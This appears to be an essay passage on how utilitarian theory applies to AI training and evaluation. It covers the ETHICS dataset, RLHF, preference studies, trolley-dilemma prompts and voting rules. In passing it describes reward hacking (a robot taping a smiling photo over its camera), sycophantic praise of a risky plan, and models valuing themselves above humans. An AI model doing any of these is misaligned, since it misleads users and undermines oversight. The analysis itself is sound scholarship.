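The utilitarian part of the ETHICS dataset, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, used comparisons to teach models what is pleasant. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, judging as a typical person from the United States would. For example, eating an apple that turned out to be sour ranked above eating a sour detergent capsule, and learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranked above learning it on your wedding day. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. A model scored each scenario separately, and it got a pair right if it gave the more pleasant scenario the higher score.

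Even a model with a perfect score would lack much of what act utilitarianism requires. The researchers had already decided to track pleasantness, so the data couldn't teach a model whether anything else is good. Each ranking also compared how pleasant scenarios were for the person in them, so no ranking required weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Discarding disputed scenarios made the labels more reliable but also removed cases where people really differ in what they find pleasant.

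The language models of 2020 did poorly on ETHICS, and its creators called their performance "low but promising". Since then, developers have relied less on such specialized datasets. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) says that training on internet text, then on instructions and human feedback, was enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar asked models to list what a good analysis should cover for each of 100 moral dilemmas, then compared the results with lists by professional philosophers. According to an AI judge, lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead of listing what to cover, they scored 68% to 72%.

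This weakens one part of Shulman and colleagues' worry, because a language model can state many considerations that no designer specified. But listing considerations may be the easy part. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, scored 85.7% for its lists and only 54.1% for its discussions. A model could also list every consideration a philosopher would and still weigh them very differently.

### Reward and welfare

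Developers use human feedback to train language models by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward.

Roff argues that reinforcement learning already commits a machine to "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". The reward signal indicates to the program what is immediately good, much as pleasure does for a hedonist. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the program chooses its actions to maximize total reward in the long run. A utilitarian likewise judges an act by how much good it will produce.

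The resemblance is real, but the totals are different. A typical reinforcement learner maximizes the expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is the discount factor. This adds up one program's rewards over time, while T(a) adds up the welfare of everyone affected. The two rank actions alike if each reward equals everybody's total welfare at that step and γ is 1, but nothing in reinforcement learning requires this.

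If the reward were the program's own pleasure, maximizing it would be egoism. Roff's illustration of a utilitarian also describes egoism, since the woman in it picks whichever option will give her the most pleasure, although Roff says elsewhere that utilitarianism isn't egoism. She also accepts that the comparison between the program and a human utilitarian is limited, because the human has social feelings and some notion of what the goal is, while the program has only the reward signal and the instruction to maximize it.

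Roff is more convincing when she says that designing a reward is a moral choice. Suppose the robot gets a point for every minute that its camera detects Ada smiling. Taking her out for an afternoon might earn 60 points, but the robot could earn 240 by taping a photograph of her smiling face over the lens for four hours. Roff says that utilitarians should have expected this behavior, which programmers call reward hacking. She compares a program that tampers with its own inputs to a person who enters Nozick's experience machine. However, the photograph gives Ada none of the pleasure that a person in the machine would feel.

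Human feedback has the same weakness, because approval of an answer doesn't measure the welfare of the people it affects. If Ada asks about a risky business plan, she may prefer the answer that praises it and then lose her savings. If some of the savings were Ben's, he would lose money too, although nobody asked him to compare the answers.

### What language models choose

We can't infer what a finished language model treats as good from its reward during training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by asking models directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model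 that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

To fit the answers, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

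If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can fit them. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1% of these sets in the largest models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and they call some of the values shocking, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

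The low rate of cycles is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently in this test, but weaker evidence that they have values of their own. A program that only predicted how a typical writer would rank the outcomes would also avoid most cycles. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models do more than repeat their training data, because their answers form a single structure that becomes more coherent as models grow. But larger models are also better at imitating a consistent writer, which could explain the greater coherence.

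The answers are also statements, not actions, and the format doesn't let the model answer that two outcomes are equally good or that the question makes no sense. Even if the rankings are real preferences, a high utility means that the model tends to choose an outcome, not that the outcome is good for anyone.

### Trolley problems and the effect of wording

Other researchers have asked whether models answer moral dilemmas as utilitarians would. Marraffini and colleagues published the Greatest Good dataset in 2025. According to *MoralReason*, it tests utilitarian decisions with 90 scenarios and is one of the few datasets to focus on a single moral theory. In the same year, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl used two dilemmas to compare OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, with GPT-4o, which doesn't. They found that o1-mini chose the utilitarian option more often, and asked whether better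 reasoning would bring about a "utilitarian turn".

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models and varied the wording. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer yes or no. The variants reversed the order of "yes" and "no", described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of pulling it, out of 100 for each wording:

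| Model | Original | Reversed order | Full description | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasons first) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasons first) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69 of the 100 cases with the original wording, so its low score there isn't evidence of a moral objection to pulling the lever. GPT-4o-mini's perfect scores may also mean little, since it kept answering "yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

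In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Reasoning seemed to make more difference here. With a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing in 71% and 43% of their answers, while GPT-4o never did. But with the original wording, o3-mini endorsed pushing only 2% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer. And GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, endorsed pushing 92% of the time when asked whether it was permissible.

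With the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt, the share of answers in favour of pulling the lever still fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or another part of the system around the model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. But the effect of wording is a reason to distrust any test that uses only one prompt.

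These dilemmas also reveal little about what a model treats as good, because hedonists and defenders of the preference view or an objective list can all agree that five deaths are usually worse than one. The answers bear on whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and someone who pulls the lever may not be a utilitarian. Himmelreich cites research in which people who gave utilitarian-seeming answers tended to have more egocentric attitudes, which is not what impartial concern for everyone's welfare should produce. A test of theories of the good would need cases like the dying woman and her prognosis, where the theories differ on what is best for one person.

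Training can make a model's answers more utilitarian without settling which consequences are good. In *MoralReason*, training raised a small model's alignment with utilitarian choices on unseen dilemmas by 0.757, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 had labeled which choices counted as utilitarian. The paper's summary of utilitarianism gives the goal as "produce the most good" without defining "good", so the small model presumably learned whatever meaning was implicit in Claude's labels.

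### Consistency and missing options

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves when the framing of a question changes within a single moral theory. They wrote four scenarios, each with three utilitarian, three duty-based and three virtue-based framings. They gave the 36 prompts to three small open models, translated the answers into formal logic, and looked for conflicts between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

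They report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure comes from one duty-based scenario, in which 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. For the utilitarian prompts, 7 of 36 pairs did, or 19%. (The paper's own table gives an average of 22%, which doesn't match its rows.)

Some of these conflicts may not be mistakes. In one scenario, a library manager has to divide limited funds between busy branches and small ones. In one prompt, funding small rural branches would bring large gains to people with no alternative, while in another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should respond to that difference, because the consequences have changed. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the models may be adjusting to the utilities implied by each prompt. A fairer test would change only the wording and keep the consequences the same.

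Most of these tests also offer only two or so options, while act utilitarianism requires choosing the best of all available options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 307 dilemmas with two options and added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. People and most of the 15 models chose the compromise more often than any other option.

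Models chose one of the two added options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants did so about 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap in the models' choices. One possible cause is that models favour the way other models write, which has nothing to do with consequences.

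Choosing a compromise isn't always a sign of good judgment either. If there is only enough antibiotic to cure one of two patients, giving half to each may cure neither. But these results show that a model's choice between two options can be a poor guide to what it would choose if it had more options.

### Combining people's moral opinions

If people disagree about what is good, a developer might combine everyone's opinions to avoid taking sides. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this moves the moral choice to deciding whose opinions to collect, how to measure them and which rule to combine them with.

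The choice of rule alone can determine the result. Suppose a company asks 100 people what a robot should do when the truth would hurt someone. They rank three options:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tell the truth | Say nothing | Lie |
| 35 | Lie | Say nothing | Tell the truth |
| 25 | Say nothing | Lie | Tell the truth |

The same opinions produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. If the option with the most first choices wins, the robot should tell the truth. If the two leading options go to a runoff, lying beats telling the truth by 60 to 40. If the company compares the options in pairs, saying nothing wins, beating the truth by 60 to 40 and lying by 65 to 35.

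Rules that use numbers involve the same kind of choice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes averaging people's utilities after rescaling them so that everyone has the same maximum and minimum, and calls this a fair way to resolve disagreements. This normalisation treats a utility monster's worst agony as no worse than Ada's. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, so the result depends on who sits in the assembly. They report that the change reduced the model's political bias.

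Baum and Slavkovik add that some questions shouldn't go to a vote. If Ben wants his own phone to block nude images, what most people think of nudity seems irrelevant. The developer has to decide which questions to leave to the individual, and combining people's opinions to decide that would raise the same problem again.

The best reply is that moving the choice can be an improvement. People who will never agree on whether pleasure is the only good may still agree that everyone affected should have a say. Baum and Slavkovik cite Gabriel and Keeling, who look for principles that a fair process could support. Such a process can make a decision legitimate even to people who think it is wrong, and a voting rule is easier to inspect than a developer's private judgment. Baum and Slavkovik accept much of this, since they want developers to make their assumptions explicit and open to revision, and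 they don't reject combining opinions as such.

A vote can produce a legitimate decision that doesn't maximize welfare. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a policy that would raise the welfare of each by 1 unit but lower the welfare of each of the other 40 by 5. A majority vote would favour the policy, although it would lower total welfare by 140 units. The policy may also affect animals and people not yet born, who have no vote. An act utilitarian could support voting as a decision procedure if it usually led to good results, but would still need a theory of welfare to judge whether it did.

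Developers have not adopted a theory that resolves the matter. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks the model to remain uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. OpenAI's Model Spec mainly sets out whose instructions take priority and what its models must not do, and it has no theory of welfare. Neither document specifies, for example, how much a dying patient's peace of mind should count against her knowledge of the truth. When someone asks one of these models what to tell her, the answer depends largely on how the model was trained to weigh the two.
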